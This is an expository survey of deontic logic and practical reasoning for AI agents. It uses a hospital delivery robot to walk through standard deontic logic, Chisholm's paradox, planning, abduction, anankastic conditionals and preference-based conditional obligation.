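# From goals and norms to chosen actions: practical reasoning in deontic logic for AI agents

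## Practical reasoning and what standard deontic logic leaves out

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. It ends in a goal, a plan, an intention or an action, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in a belief about how things are. Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation, permission and prohibition. Its name comes from the ancient Greek *déon*, meaning "that which is binding". Medieval Islamic and European authors already compared obligation with necessity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the subject became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work.

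Practical reasoning and deontic logic meet wherever an agent must follow rules while pursuing a goal, as a self-driving car or a hospital delivery robot does. Designers of such agents would like a formal account of how to get from goals, rules and facts to an action. Deontic logic seems the natural place to look for one, but its best-known system, standard deontic logic, covers only a small part of that reasoning.

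### Goals, norms and obligations

A goal is a state of affairs the agent is trying to bring about. A norm is a rule, usually conditional, that requires, forbids or allows something. Norms can be legal, social or ethical. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives traffic law, queuing and fairness as examples. Deontic logicians also study constitutive norms, which define what counts as what within an institution, for example that cars count as vehicles. Regulative norms, which concern what an agent must, may or must not do, matter most for choosing an action.

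An obligation is what the norms require given the facts of a particular situation. It differs from a norm, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The order "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, whereas "John ought to leave the room" is true or false depending on whether somebody with the authority to give the order did so. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call the second kind of sentence a normative proposition and describe the study of such propositions as the field's mainstream approach.

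*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) uses different notation for a norm and the obligation that follows from it. It writes a conditional norm as **O**(r|p), "r is explicitly obligatory given p", with a bold O. The norm belongs to the system whether or not p is the case. Once p holds, the norm is in effect, and the plain obligation Or follows. The paper does not write the norm as an ordinary "if p, then Or" because in propositional logic an if-then sentence is true whenever its condition is false. In a hospital that is not on fire, every conceivable fire rule would therefore hold, including absurd ones.

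### The hospital robot

One small example is enough to show where the difficulties lie. A hospital robot has the goal of delivering medicine by noon. It can go through a ward or take a detour around it, and only the route through the ward is fast enough. The robot has a warning chime that it can switch on or off. Three norms apply to it:

- N1: do not enter the ward.
- N2: if you stay out of the ward, keep the warning chime on.
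- N3: if you enter the ward, turn the chime off.

N3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which means it yields an obligation only when the robot violates another one, here the obligation from N1. Such a norm is reasonable in a hospital. The robot should not be in the ward because patients are asleep there, but if it is there anyway, it should at least be quiet.

The robot has two choices to make, so it has four options.

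| Option | Medicine delivered by noon? | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, chime off | Yes | N1 |
| Ward, chime on | Yes | N1 and N3 |
| Detour, chime on | No | None |
| Detour, chime off | No | N2 |

No option both achieves the goal and respects every norm, but two of the four are easy to discard. Going through the ward with the chime on achieves the same as going through it quietly and adds a violation. Taking the detour in silence breaks a norm and gains nothing over taking it with the chime on. The harder choice is between going through the ward quietly and taking the detour with the chime on, which depends on how much N1 matters compared with a punctual delivery. A theory of practical reasoning should be able to reproduce both the elimination of the first two options and the choice between the other two.

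### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. Op means "it is obligatory that p". SDL defines p as forbidden when O¬p holds and permissible when O¬p does not hold.

The semantics uses possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might be. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, define a model as a triple (W, R, V). W is a non-empty set of worlds. R is a relation that links each world to its ideal alternatives, the worlds in which everything is as it ought to be. V fixes which propositional letters are true in which worlds. The clause for obligation is then:

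Op is true at world s if and only if p is true at every world t such that Rst.

R must be serial, which means that every world has at least one ideal alternative. In the terms of modal logic this makes SDL the system KD, after its two characteristic axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under K, if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, then q is obligatory. D excludes conflicting obligations and is valid because of seriality, which means that every world has at least one ideal alternative. If Op and O¬p were both true at a world, p and ¬p would both hold in each of its ideal alternatives, which is impossible because no world contains a contradiction. The rules of inference are modus ponens and necessitation, by which anything provable is also obligatory.

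SDL has no axiom Op → p, and should not have one, since agents do violate their obligations. Its conclusions mostly come from logical consequence within the ideal worlds. If q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op, so O(p ∧ q) implies both Op and Oq. The same rule produces Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it.

### The robot in standard deontic logic

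Let w stand for "the robot enters the ward", c for "the chime is on" and g for "the medicine arrives by noon". N1 becomes O¬w. N2 can become O(¬w → c), and axiom K then gives Oc, so in every ideal world the robot takes the detour with its chime on. N3 has no satisfactory translation in SDL once the other norms are in place, a problem known as Chisholm's paradox.

The SDL derivation shows that the detour with the chime on is the only option that violates no norm. It doesn't answer the original question of whether the robot should take that option, because it doesn't use the robot's goal. The same formulas would hold if the robot had nothing to deliver, and whether the package contained a sleeping pill or an antidote.

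Suppose next that the detour is closed and the robot has to go through the ward. It can do so with the chime on or off, and off is plainly better. SDL does not rank either option above the other, because neither occurs in an ideal world. Pigozzi and van der Torre identify this as a limitation of the semantics, which divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal, while many situations call for a trade-off between violations. Xavier Parent makes a similar point in his chapter of Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems, Volume 2* (2021), describing the semantics as a binary classification into good and bad.

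One could try to add the goal to the logic. Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that O can be read as a goal operator, so Og can express the robot's goal alongside O¬w. Delivery by noon requires going through the ward, so g → w is true in every world of the model. Given Og, all ideal worlds are g-worlds, so they are also w-worlds, and Ow follows. Together with O¬w this contradicts axiom D, so the logic treats an ordinary predicament as an inconsistency.

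Dropping D does not help, because the rest of the system still derives O(w ∧ ¬w) from Ow and O¬w. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also derives Oq for every q. The robot would be obliged to enter, to stay out, and to do everything else the language can express. The other obvious repair is to use separate operators for goals and obligations. The formulas are then consistent and describe the conflict correctly, but the logic still gives the robot no reason to choose one action over the other.

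Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that SDL also leaves out the norms themselves, representing only the obligations and permissions that result from them in a given context. The formula O¬w does not record the rule behind it, or that rule's conditions or rank. If the hospital gave urgent deliveries priority over N1, somebody would have to work out the consequence outside the logic and delete the formula by hand.

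Deontic logicians already know about these problems. Broersen and colleagues call the word "standard" in standard deontic logic (SDL) a misnomer, because the field no longer treats the system as a standard. It is still used as a benchmark because it is simple and easy to extend with operators for time, knowledge or action. A criticism that matters for practical reasoning therefore has to go beyond the defects of SDL.

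### Thomason's diagnosis

In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, the logician Richmond Thomason (2016) argues that deontic logic as traditionally conceived is a logic of deduction, interpreted in terms of the states or possible worlds within which an agent should try to remain. Practical reasoning also involves planning actions, choosing among them, committing to them and carrying them out. On this view, a better treatment of N3 or a finer ranking of worlds would improve the account of which states the robot should stay in, but would not cover most of its deliberation.

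How much is left becomes clearer from Thomason's provisional division of the subject. He sorts practical reasoning by the kind of conclusion it reaches, and finds six kinds. In terms of the robot they are:

1. Goals, which then set off planning. A nurse's order arrives, and the robot adopts the goal of delivering the medicine by noon.
2. Plans, with the subgoals they contain. To go through the ward, the robot must first reach its door.
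3. Preferences that come out of reasoning about trade-offs and risk. A late dose is worse than a brief intrusion, or the other way round.
4. Intentions, which are commitments about what to do and, to some extent, when to do it. The robot settles on the ward route and stops considering the detour.
5. Immediate decisions about which plan to execute. Two deliveries are waiting, and the robot starts on one of them.
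6. Adjustments to an activity that is already under way. A bed blocks the corridor, and the robot steers around it.

An obligation such as O¬w bears most directly on planning. Thomason accepts that obligations can constrain reasoning from ends to means, but agents do not always treat them as constraints. He cites a case from the American National Society of Professional Engineers in which a senior state highway official wanted to join a firm. State law required him to wait a year before taking a position with a company that did business with his department. The state refused him permission, and he joined the firm anyway as an "independent contractor". The society's review board judged this unethical. In Thomason's reading, the official may have weighed ethics on a par with salary and other factors, but he did not let it rule out any options. A formal account has to distinguish norms that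 exclude an option from norms that merely count against it, and SDL cannot express this difference.

The division also explains why Thomason wants a model of the agent inside the theory. Traditional logical theories have a formal language, a definition of what follows from what, and perhaps a proof procedure, but no model of the reasoner. Mathematics does not need one, since a proof is valid whoever carries it out. In deliberation, however, what the robot can sensibly conclude at ten to twelve depends on its existing commitments, what its sensors have just registered and how much time it has to compute.

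Thomason's evidence is partly historical. In the 1960s philosophers debated "imperative inference", or how one command could follow from another, and made little progress. Thomason blames their reliance on deduction, their use of examples like "Close the door", and the lack of any model of the agent who carries out the command. Computer scientists later built a successful logic of programs, which are also commands, by modelling how the machine that executes them passes from state to state. In *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (2011), a shorter version of the survey, Thomason adds that the philosophers failed to see that finding means to an end resembles heuristic search more than proof.

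An agent that senses its surroundings and acts on its own plans needs many more abilities than a program executor, which is about the simplest kind of agent. New information can activate conditional goals, some of them urgent, so the agent must be interruptible. It must commit to plans, because its intentions limit what it can sensibly plan next. It must also schedule those plans, monitor their execution and repair them when they fail. None of these abilities is a relation between sentences, which is the strongest reason to think that no consequence relation, however refined, could account for all of practical reasoning.

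Thomason identifies the gap more convincingly than he explains how to close it. He concedes that no adequate logic of practical reasoning exists yet, though he thinks the materials for one do. His six parts are unevenly developed, with extensive work on planning but no useful research that he knew of on choosing what to do at an idle moment. He also expects the eventual theory to be less unified than logicians are used to, with different tools for different phases.

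Deontic logic has meanwhile moved towards the selection of actions. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) introduces a formula for "agent i ought to perform action α under condition φ" and compares actions by the expected deontic value of their outcomes. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's system, the agent chooses the decision with the least total weight of norm violations. The logic supplies the obligations, and the agent chooses by solving a separate optimisation problem. This arrangement fits Thomason's picture rather well, but it covers only selection, which is one part of what he asks for.

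### From goals and norms to an action

The robot therefore needs several kinds of reasoning to get from its goal and norms to moving down a corridor. It has to find a means to its goal, and here the only one is the route through the ward. It has to work out which norms apply and what they make obligatory. It also has to represent what each action would bring about, including uncertain outcomes. When the goal and the obligations conflict, it needs a way to decide which to follow, such as a fixed priority, a weighing of violations or a rule for dropping goals. It must then commit to a plan and carry it out, often among people and machines that have their own goals and norms.

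The conditions of N2 and N3 concern the robot's own route, so it cannot compute its obligations first and then plan around them. For each plan it considers, it has to determine which obligations would hold if it carried that plan out.

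## Reasoning from a goal to a means

The robot can check a plan against its norms only once it has a plan, and to find one it has to reason from its goal to some way of achieving it. Philosophers have discussed this kind of reasoning since Aristotle, usually under the name "practical syllogism". In 1966 Anthony Kenny revived one of Aristotle's examples, in which a doctor chooses a treatment on the old theory that health depends on a balance of bodily fluids, or humours. Slightly adapted from Thomason's survey, it runs:

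- This man is to recover.
- If his humours are in balance, he will recover.
- If he gets warm, his humours will be in balance.
- If I rub him, he will get warm.
- So I'll rub him.

Kenny counted desires, duties and relevant facts among the premises and took the conclusion to be an action. Spielthenner (2013), in *On Normative Practical Reasoning*, lists rival proposals for the conclusion: an intention, a decision, an imperative, a desire and a normative judgement. The formal difficulty is the same whichever proposal is adopted.

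### Sufficient means and necessary means

P stands for the recovery, Q for the balance of humours, R for warmth and S for the rubbing. The doctor infers S from P, Q → P, R → Q and S → R, which is invalid in propositional logic. If the man recovers by himself, P can be true while Q, R and S are false. All three conditionals are then true because their antecedents are false, but the conclusion is false. Kaneko (2024), in *Practical Syllogisms*, also finds the general pattern invalid. In that pattern, an agent wants q, believes that p leads to q, and concludes p.

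In deontic logic, OS still does not follow from OP and the same conditionals, since there may be ideal worlds in which the patient recovers without being rubbed. Stipulating that the pattern is valid would be unwise, because if rubbing the patient warms him, so does rubbing him and breaking his arm, and the doctor could then conclude that he should do both.

According to *The Inference to the Best Means* (1976), Kenny and Elizabeth Anscombe both argued that practical reasoning permits inferences with no counterpart in theoretical reasoning. Thomason credits Kenny with identifying an important type of practical reasoning and exposing a serious problem with formalising it in propositional logic. In his view, however, Kenny's theory does not seem to give an account of validity that fits the doctor's reasoning.

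Von Wright kept deduction and changed the premises. Aristotle's doctor has a way of achieving each step, but von Wright's doctor has the only way. Unless he rubs the man, the man will not get warm, and the same holds for each later step up to the goal. The conditionals are now P → Q, Q → R and R → S, so S follows from P by three applications of modus ponens. With an obligation operator, axiom K leads from OP to OS in the same way. This is how the robot's contradictory obligation Ow followed from Og and g → w.

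The repair is valid, but Thomason objects that its premises are usually implausible. There are many ways to warm a patient, and reasoning about means typically involves choosing among them. The robot's case fits von Wright's pattern only because just one route in the example is fast enough. If the hospital opened an equally quick service lift, it would follow only that the robot must use the ward or the lift. The robot would still have to choose one of them to make the delivery.

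Ordinary deliberation can justify an action that isn't necessary for the goal. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) distinguishes three ways a goal can justify an action: the action may be a necessary means, the best means, or one that is good enough. Deduction handles necessary means. For the other two, computer scientists have developed methods that search for an action instead of deducing it.

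### Planning

A planning problem, as Thomason sets it out, has three components:

1. An initial state, which a list of positive and negative facts can describe.
2. A goal, given as conditions that a state must satisfy.
3. A set of actions. Each has preconditions and effects, linked by a causal axiom: if state s satisfies the preconditions of action a, then the state Result(a, s) satisfies its effects.

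A solution is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one satisfying the goal. In the doctor's case, the planner can start from recovery and work backwards through balance and warmth to rubbing, an action whose preconditions already hold. It can then check forwards that the man recovers in Result(rub, s). This check deduces the goal from the action, whereas Kenny's formalisation was meant to deduce the action from the goal. A warm bath may pass the same check, in which case both plans are correct.

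The hard part is specifying what Result(a, s) contains. The causal axiom for rubbing covers only warmth, so it does not settle whether the man still has a broken toe afterwards or whether the window is still open. Most facts persist through most actions, which Thomason calls causal inertia. A planner needs a principle that carries these facts over without a separate axiom for every fact that each action leaves unchanged, and finding one is the frame problem. No single solution has prevailed, but Thomason judges that the surviving formalisms give intuitively correct results over a wide range of test cases. He thinks they largely solve the problem on which the philosophers of the 1960s got stuck.

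### Abduction

Abduction is reasoning that looks for assumptions from which a given conclusion would follow. Detectives and doctors use it to explain what they observe. Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, use it to choose actions as well. Their framework is a tuple ⟨P, G, A, <⟩:

- P is a logic program, a set of rules and facts representing the agent's beliefs, including beliefs about what actions bring about.
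- G is a set of goals, written in first-order logic.
- A is a set of atomic sentences that the agent may assume, such as the actions open to it.
- < is a strict partial order on models, where M < M′ means that M′ is better.

Adding a set of assumptions Δ to P gives a unique minimal model, min(P ∪ Δ), which contains the facts derivable from P and Δ. Everything else counts as false. A set Δ ⊆ A is a solution if G is true in M = min(P ∪ Δ) and no other Δ′ ⊆ A gives a better model in which G is also true.

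For the doctor, P contains the three causal rules, G is recovery, and A contains only rubbing. If Δ is empty, nothing is derivable and the man does not recover. If Δ = {rub}, then warmth, balance and recovery all follow. The counterexample to Kenny's inference, in which the man recovers by himself, no longer arises because a minimal model contains no fact without a derivation. This is a strong assumption, since it requires the doctor to have listed every cause of recovery that matters.

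If bathing also warms the patient and belongs to A, there are three ways to satisfy the goal: rubbing, bathing, or both. A preference for models without bathing leaves rubbing as the only solution. Kowalski and Satoh keep such preferences outside the logic, where a cost function or a simple ordering of rules can supply them. In their map-colouring example, the goals require a colour for every country and different colours for neighbours, while using few colours is a separate criterion. A program that has found a solution with five colours can then abandon any partial attempt that already uses five, and it can stop at any time with the best solution so far. An agent with time to optimise can therefore aim for the best solution under this definition, while one that must settle for good enough can use the same definition to judge the solutions it finds.

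By definition, Op ("p is obligatory") follows from the framework if p is true in all the best models of G. G contains norms as well as the agent's own goals. Every member of G must be true, so a norm that the agent can violate needs an explicit alternative, such as "do not steal, or face punishment", with the first disjunct preferred.

This handles the robot's contrary-to-duty norm, which standard deontic logic could not represent satisfactorily. Following Kowalski and Satoh's treatment of Chisholm's paradox, we can put N2 and N3 into G as ¬w → c and w → ¬c, let A be {w, c}, and express N1 as a preference for models without w. Exactly two minimal models satisfy G, {c} (the detour with the chime on) and {w} (the ward with the chime off). The first is better, so O¬w and Oc follow. If the detour is closed and w becomes a fact, only {w} remains and O¬c follows, as it should.

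However, Ow also follows, because w is now true in every model. Kowalski and Satoh concede that such results are unintuitive, but reply that deontic logicians pay too much attention to what obligations imply and too little to how an agent can satisfy them. Their best example is Ross's paradox. The obligation to mail the letter still implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, but no solution includes burning it, so an agent that acts on solutions will not burn the letter. This is a good answer for an agent that has to act, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants a list of the robot's obligations and finds "be in the ward" on it.

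The framework also leaves the modeller who writes G to resolve the robot's main conflict. If the modeller makes delivery by noon a strict goal and gives N1 an alternative, the robot must go through the ward. If N1 is strict and delivery by noon has an alternative, the robot must stay out. If both have alternatives, the robot's choice depends on <.

### "If you want p, you ought to do q"

People often explain how to achieve a goal with a conditional such as "if you want X, you ought to do Y" or "if you want X, you must do Y". Kowalski and Satoh discuss a notice on the London Underground that tells passengers to press a button in an emergency to alert the driver. They read it as a causal rule, "the driver is alerted if you press the button", plus a hint to use the rule backwards, from goal to action. Linguists have found that "if you want" conditionals are harder to analyse than this reading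 suggests.

The standard example of an anankastic conditional (from the Greek for necessity) is "If you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train". Sæbø's *Anankastic conditionals* traces the term to von Wright, who applied it to statements that one thing is a necessary condition of another. The example is puzzling because it seems to make wanting to go to Harlem sufficient for having to take the A train, yet people understand it to mean that you will not get to Harlem without the A train. If "can" replaces "have to", the sentence usually presents the train as a sufficient means, the relation Kenny's doctor relied on.

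Condoravdi and Lauer (2016), in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals*, explain why we can't interpret the sentence by adding the trip to Harlem to the listener's actual goals and checking what happens in the worlds that satisfy them best. Suppose the listener really wants to go to Hoboken, which only the PATH train serves. Some of the best worlds are then Harlem worlds and others are Hoboken worlds. The listener takes the A train in only some of them, so this interpretation makes a plainly true sentence false. Their proposal relies on a reading of "want" that expresses an action-relevant preference, one that guides what the agent does, rather than a passing desire.

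Kees van Berkel, Dov Gabbay and Leendert van der Torre build on this distinction in their contribution to Liu, Marra and colleagues' *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021). In their example, Dr. Smoke craves a cigarette. Prof. Pragmatics tells him that if he wants to smoke, he must buy cigarettes, and Prof. Restraint tells him that if he wants to smoke, he must not buy them. Both remarks sound reasonable, but if Smoke does want to smoke, naive detachment implies that he both must and must not buy cigarettes.

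Van Berkel and colleagues separate two kinds of desire, mere (D₁) and action-relevant (D₂), and two kinds of "must", one about achieving goals (O₁) and one about norms (O₂). This gives four readings of "if you want p, you must do q":

| "Want" | "Must" | Condition under which q must hold | Possible advice to Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₂ | O₁ | He optimally achieves p and his other known goals | Buy cigarettes, as the way to smoke |
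| D₁ | O₁ | He optimally achieves his known goals while desiring p | Don't buy them, or you will smoke and ruin your health |
| D₂ | O₂ | p comes about | Buy them, since stealing is forbidden |
| D₁ | O₂ | He desires p | Don't buy them, since smoking is forbidden and you would give in |

The first row is the anankastic conditional proper, (C, D₂p) ⇒ O₁(q, Σ ∧ p), where C is what the speaker knows and Σ is the listener's known goals. In addition, p must be compatible with C. The second row replaces p with D₁p in the condition on O₁, so the craving becomes a fact to plan around and smoking is no longer a goal.

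The logic can exclude readings even when the speakers don't specify what they mean. The two remarks cannot both be true on the same reading without further context, because neither kind of "must" can require both q and ¬q under one consistent condition. If Restraint knows that Smoke has the goal of staying healthy and that smoking would defeat it, her remark cannot be anankastic, since Smoke cannot achieve both goals. If instead she knows that he has a duty to keep a promise to buy cigarettes for a friend, both deontic readings of "must not buy" are excluded. Because their remarks can have different readings, the professors can disagree without contradicting each other, but this does not settle whether Smoke should go to the shop. The paper leaves open whether, and in what form, one may detach "you must do q" from such a conditional.

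### Is the "ought" of means the "ought" of norms?

The two uses of "ought" behave differently under detachment. The philosopher R. A. Briggs discusses a variant of a well-known example: if you want to hurt my feelings, you should make fun of my ears. Even if you do want to hurt my feelings, it seems false that you should make fun of my ears, because hurting people is wrong. In *Whither Anankastics?*, Dunaway and Silk treat this as a general pattern in which people accept the conditional and its antecedent but resist the consequent.

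Briggs reports one response, that "should" changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion. This seems right. A malicious person can learn from the conditional which insult would work, and this is good information however wrong the insult is. Spielthenner notes that "A ought to heat the hut", the conclusion of one of von Wright's examples, can likewise mean merely that the hut will not become habitable unless A heats it. Even someone who wants the hut to stay cold can agree with that statement of fact.

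A deeper disagreement concerns where any "ought" gets its authority. Finlay (2023) contrasts a Humean tradition, which explains "ought" through desires, with a Kantian one, which takes it to express a command of reason independent of desire. Many Humeans are also instrumentalists, who hold that agents ought only to do what best satisfies their own desires. On this view, N1 gives the robot's designers a reason to keep it out of the ward only if doing so serves something the designers want, such as undisturbed patients.

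The two uses behave differently, however that dispute is resolved. If the nurse cancels the order, the robot no longer has any instrumental reason to go through the ward, but N1 still applies. Kowalski and Satoh use a single operator for both, which is convenient for computing an action but leaves it unclear whether "the robot ought to enter the ward" expresses a hospital rule or merely the shortest route. A system that has to explain its decisions should distinguish the two uses, as van Berkel and colleagues do.

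### The robot without its norms

Suppose the robot is at the pharmacy at 11:50, holding the medicine, with its chime on. Its goal is to deliver the medicine by noon, and for now it has no norms. It has five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the ward door | At the pharmacy | At the ward door | 2 |
| Cross the ward | At the ward door | At the destination | 5 |
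| Take the detour | At the pharmacy | At the destination | 20 |
| Hand over the medicine | At the destination, holding the medicine | Medicine delivered | 1 |
| Switch off the chime | Chime on | Chime off | 0 |

Working backwards, the planner finds that the robot must hand over the medicine and must first reach the destination. The detour would complete the delivery at 12:11. Going to the door, crossing the ward and handing over the medicine would complete it at 11:58, so the planner returns that sequence. Even here, the planner needs a solution to the frame problem, because no effect in the table guarantees that the robot still holds the medicine after crossing the ward.

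The chime is still on by the same inertia. Switching it off would take no time, but it would add a step that contributes nothing to the goal, so a planner that ranks shorter plans higher leaves it out. The robot therefore crosses the ward with its chime sounding, which violates both N1 and N3. This was one of the two options that were easy to discard once the norms were considered. Adding the norms afterwards, for example by comparing the plans' violations, can correct the choice only if the planner also generates the quieter plan.

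### Framing the problem

Someone had to decide which actions to put in the table. Thomason points out that no planning problem includes every action the agent could perform or every fact about the world, so there has to be some way to work out from a goal, such as getting to the airport, which actions and facts are relevant. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the corresponding question in decision theory as the "small worlds problem", and Thomason complains that economists mostly assume somebody has already solved it. He offers little himself beyond suggesting that ontologies (structured inventories of the kinds of things in a domain) would help.

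A frame can also turn out to be too small while the agent is carrying out its plan. In one of Thomason's examples, a man takes a bus to visit his stockbroker and discovers in the lobby that the office is on the 22nd floor. He strongly dislikes lifts, so he has to reconsider. His plan was sound for the problem as he had framed it, but he had not taken lifts into account.

When an agent is subject to norms, its designers have to consult those norms before planning starts to find out which facts the planner must track, because the goal is a poor guide to what belongs in the frame. The chime and the sleeping patients don't affect whether the medicine arrives by noon, so a frame drawn from the goal alone would omit both, and the robot could not represent a violation of N3.

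They also have to list a wide range of actions, because von Wright's "only way" always means the only way among the actions listed. The robot must choose between the ward and a late delivery partly because its list doesn't include calling a nurse to fetch the medicine.

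## Conditional obligations as rankings of possible worlds

To check a plan against its norms, the robot must work out what would be obligatory if it carried the plan out. For the route through the ward, it must apply N3, which requires it to turn the chime off if it enters. Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't express N3 properly alongside N1 and N2, for a reason the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found in 1963. Pigozzi and van der Torre trace the conditional obligation operator O(q|p) directly to his example, and they report that deontic logicians still test every new system on such cases first.

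### Chisholm's paradox

Chisholm's example consists of four sentences:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that he announces his visit if he goes.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to announce a visit.
4. He doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Together they seem to imply that he ought not to announce a visit. N1, N2, N3 and the fact that the robot enters the ward have the same structure, with staying out replacing going to help and the chime replacing the announcement.

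SDL can put the O in front of a whole conditional or only in front of its consequent. This yields three standard translations, here applied to the robot:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | O¬w | O¬w | O¬w |
| N2 | O(¬w → c) | O(¬w → c) | ¬w → Oc |
| N3 | w → O¬c | O(w → ¬c) | w → O¬c |
| Fact | w | w | w |
| Defect | Inconsistent | N3 follows from N1 | N2 follows from the fact |

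Version A stays closest to Chisholm's wording. Oc follows from N1 and N2 by axiom K, and O¬c follows from N3 and w by modus ponens, but axiom D rules out having both. In version B, the robot stays out of the ward in every ideal world, so every conditional that starts with "if it enters" is true there. N1 therefore implies N3, but it also implies the opposite rule, O(w → c). In version C, N2 is true merely because the robot has entered the ward.

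One repair is to write N2 and N3 as □(¬w → Oc) and □(w → O¬c), where □ means "in every world". The set is then consistent and has no redundant members. But once the robot has entered, O¬w and O¬c are both true, so in every ideal alternative the robot takes the detour with its chime off, which breaks N2. Another repair uses separate operators for primary and secondary obligations, so that O₁c and O₂¬c can both be true. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that the same norm can be primary or secondary depending on the other norms. If the hospital repealed N1, N3 would become a primary norm without a change in wording. A further rule for robots that enter with the chime on would need a third operator, O₃, and so on.

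The pattern is common outside logic textbooks. Commercial contracts require a supplier who delivers late to inform the customer, pay a penalty or replace the goods. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which uses the failed translations in a logic course, gives an example with the same structure from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

### The best worlds in which a condition holds

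In the late 1960s Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson replaced SDL's division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal with a ranking. A preference model is a triple (W, ≥, V), where W and V are the worlds and the valuation, as in SDL, and s ≥ t means that world s is at least as good as world t. The relation ≥ is reflexive and transitive. The clause for conditional obligation is:

O(q|p) is true if and only if q is true in all the best p-worlds.

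*Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) expresses the clause with a function f that returns the best p-worlds, so that O(q|p) holds when f(p) ⊆ ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the set of q-worlds. An unconditional obligation Oq is O(q|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, and depends on the best worlds overall. The permission P(q|p) holds when q is true in at least one of the best p-worlds. Models usually must also satisfy a limit condition, which requires that there be a best p-world if p is true in some world. Without it, the set of best p-worlds could be empty, and everything would then be obligatory given p.

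The robot's norms fit this ranking of its four options:

detour, chime on > detour, chime off > ward, chime off > ward, chime on

The obligations can be read off it directly:

- In the best world overall, the robot takes the detour with the chime on, so O¬w (N1) and Oc hold.
- The best detour world has the chime on, so O(c|¬w) holds (N2).
- The best ward world has the chime off, so O(¬c|w) holds (N3).

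All three norms remain true if w is true, and none of them implies another. The semantics also ranks the two ways of crossing the ward when the detour is closed, which SDL could not do.

However, the three norms do not determine the whole ranking, because they would still hold if the two middle options changed places. Under the ranking above, O(¬w|¬c) holds, so a robot whose chime is broken should take the detour in silence. If the middle options are reversed, O(w|¬c) holds and the robot should go through the ward, because N2 then matters more than N1. Whoever builds the model has to choose between the two rankings, and a hospital may never have considered that choice.

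### Axioms, and a condition from the theory of choice

Åqvist's system G is a standard logic for these models. Its main axioms are as follows, where ◇p means that p is true in at least one world.

- COK: O(q → r|p) → (O(q|p) → O(r|p))
- Id: O(p|p)
- Ext: □(p ↔ q) → (O(r|p) ↔ O(r|q))
- Sh: O(r|p ∧ q) → O(q → r|p)
- D*: ◇p → (O(q|p) → P(q|p))
- S: (P(q|p) ∧ O(q → r|p)) → O(r|p ∧ q)

COK is axiom K under a condition. D* excludes conflicting obligations under any condition that can be true. Ext ensures that equivalent conditions give rise to the same obligations. Id is the most disputed of the six because it makes O(w|w) a theorem, meaning that given that the robot enters the ward, it ought to enter the ward. Kowalski and Satoh's framework produced a similar oddity. The theorem is harmless as long as O(w|w) means only that every best ward world is a ward world.

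Axiom S corresponds to a condition on rational choice named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose someone picks the best items from a menu, and the menu then shrinks. If some of those best items remain, Arrow's condition requires them to be exactly the best items on the smaller menu. In a preference model, the p-worlds are the menu, and adding q to p removes the worlds where q is false. If q is permitted given p, then q is true in some of the best p-worlds, and these are exactly the best (p ∧ q)-worlds. So if q → r is obligatory given p, r is obligatory given p ∧ q.

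Xavier Parent's survey in Gabbay and colleagues shows that S is equivalent to a principle called rational monotony:

(P(q|p) ∧ O(r|p)) → O(r|p ∧ q)

An agent's other obligations thus stay the same when it does something permitted. If the detour has two equally good corridors, the robot must keep its chime on in whichever it takes. The principle does not apply to entering the ward, which is forbidden, and it should not, because Oc holds but O(c|w) does not. A logic that let us add any condition to an obligation would contradict N3.

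Arrow's condition depends on the worlds being comparable. Suppose a is better than b, while c is comparable with neither, and count a world as best if no other is strictly better. The best worlds are then a and c. Let r be true in a and c but not in b, and let q be true only in b and c. Then r is obligatory and q is permitted. Given q, a is excluded and b becomes one of the best worlds, so r is no longer obligatory. A hospital that cannot say whether waking a patient is worse than breaching another patient's privacy may therefore have rules that violate S.

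### The detachment dilemma

A robot that has to move needs an unconditional obligation such as O¬c, which can be derived in two natural ways. Factual detachment derives Oq from O(q|p) and the fact p. Deontic detachment derives Oq from O(q|p) and the obligation Op. When the robot is in the ward, factual detachment from N3 yields O¬c, while deontic detachment from N1 and N2 yields Oc. A logic with D* and both rules is therefore inconsistent here.

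The preference semantics validates deontic detachment. From O(c|¬w), axiom Sh derives O(¬w → c), and COK combines this with O¬w to give Oc. Factual detachment fails because unconditional obligations depend on the best worlds overall, which are the same wherever the robot is. Even if it is already rolling past the beds, the semantics yields Oc, "the chime ought to be on". Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the main drawback of the approach, which represents the norms well but hardly accounts for the fact of the violation.

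Logicians have tried many ways around the dilemma:

- Deriving both obligations in a logic that tolerates the conflict. A conflict is no help in choosing an action, though, and the robot's case doesn't look like a real dilemma.
- Weakening deontic detachment so that it yields only the package O(¬w ∧ c), "take the detour with the chime on". Factual detachment can then yield O¬c. The logic must give up the inference from O(¬w ∧ c) to Oc, a small loss for an agent that gets no credit for sounding its chime in the ward.
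- Treating obligations as constraints and not as premises. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) takes this approach in answer set programming, a form of logic programming, and lets one constraint pre-empt another.
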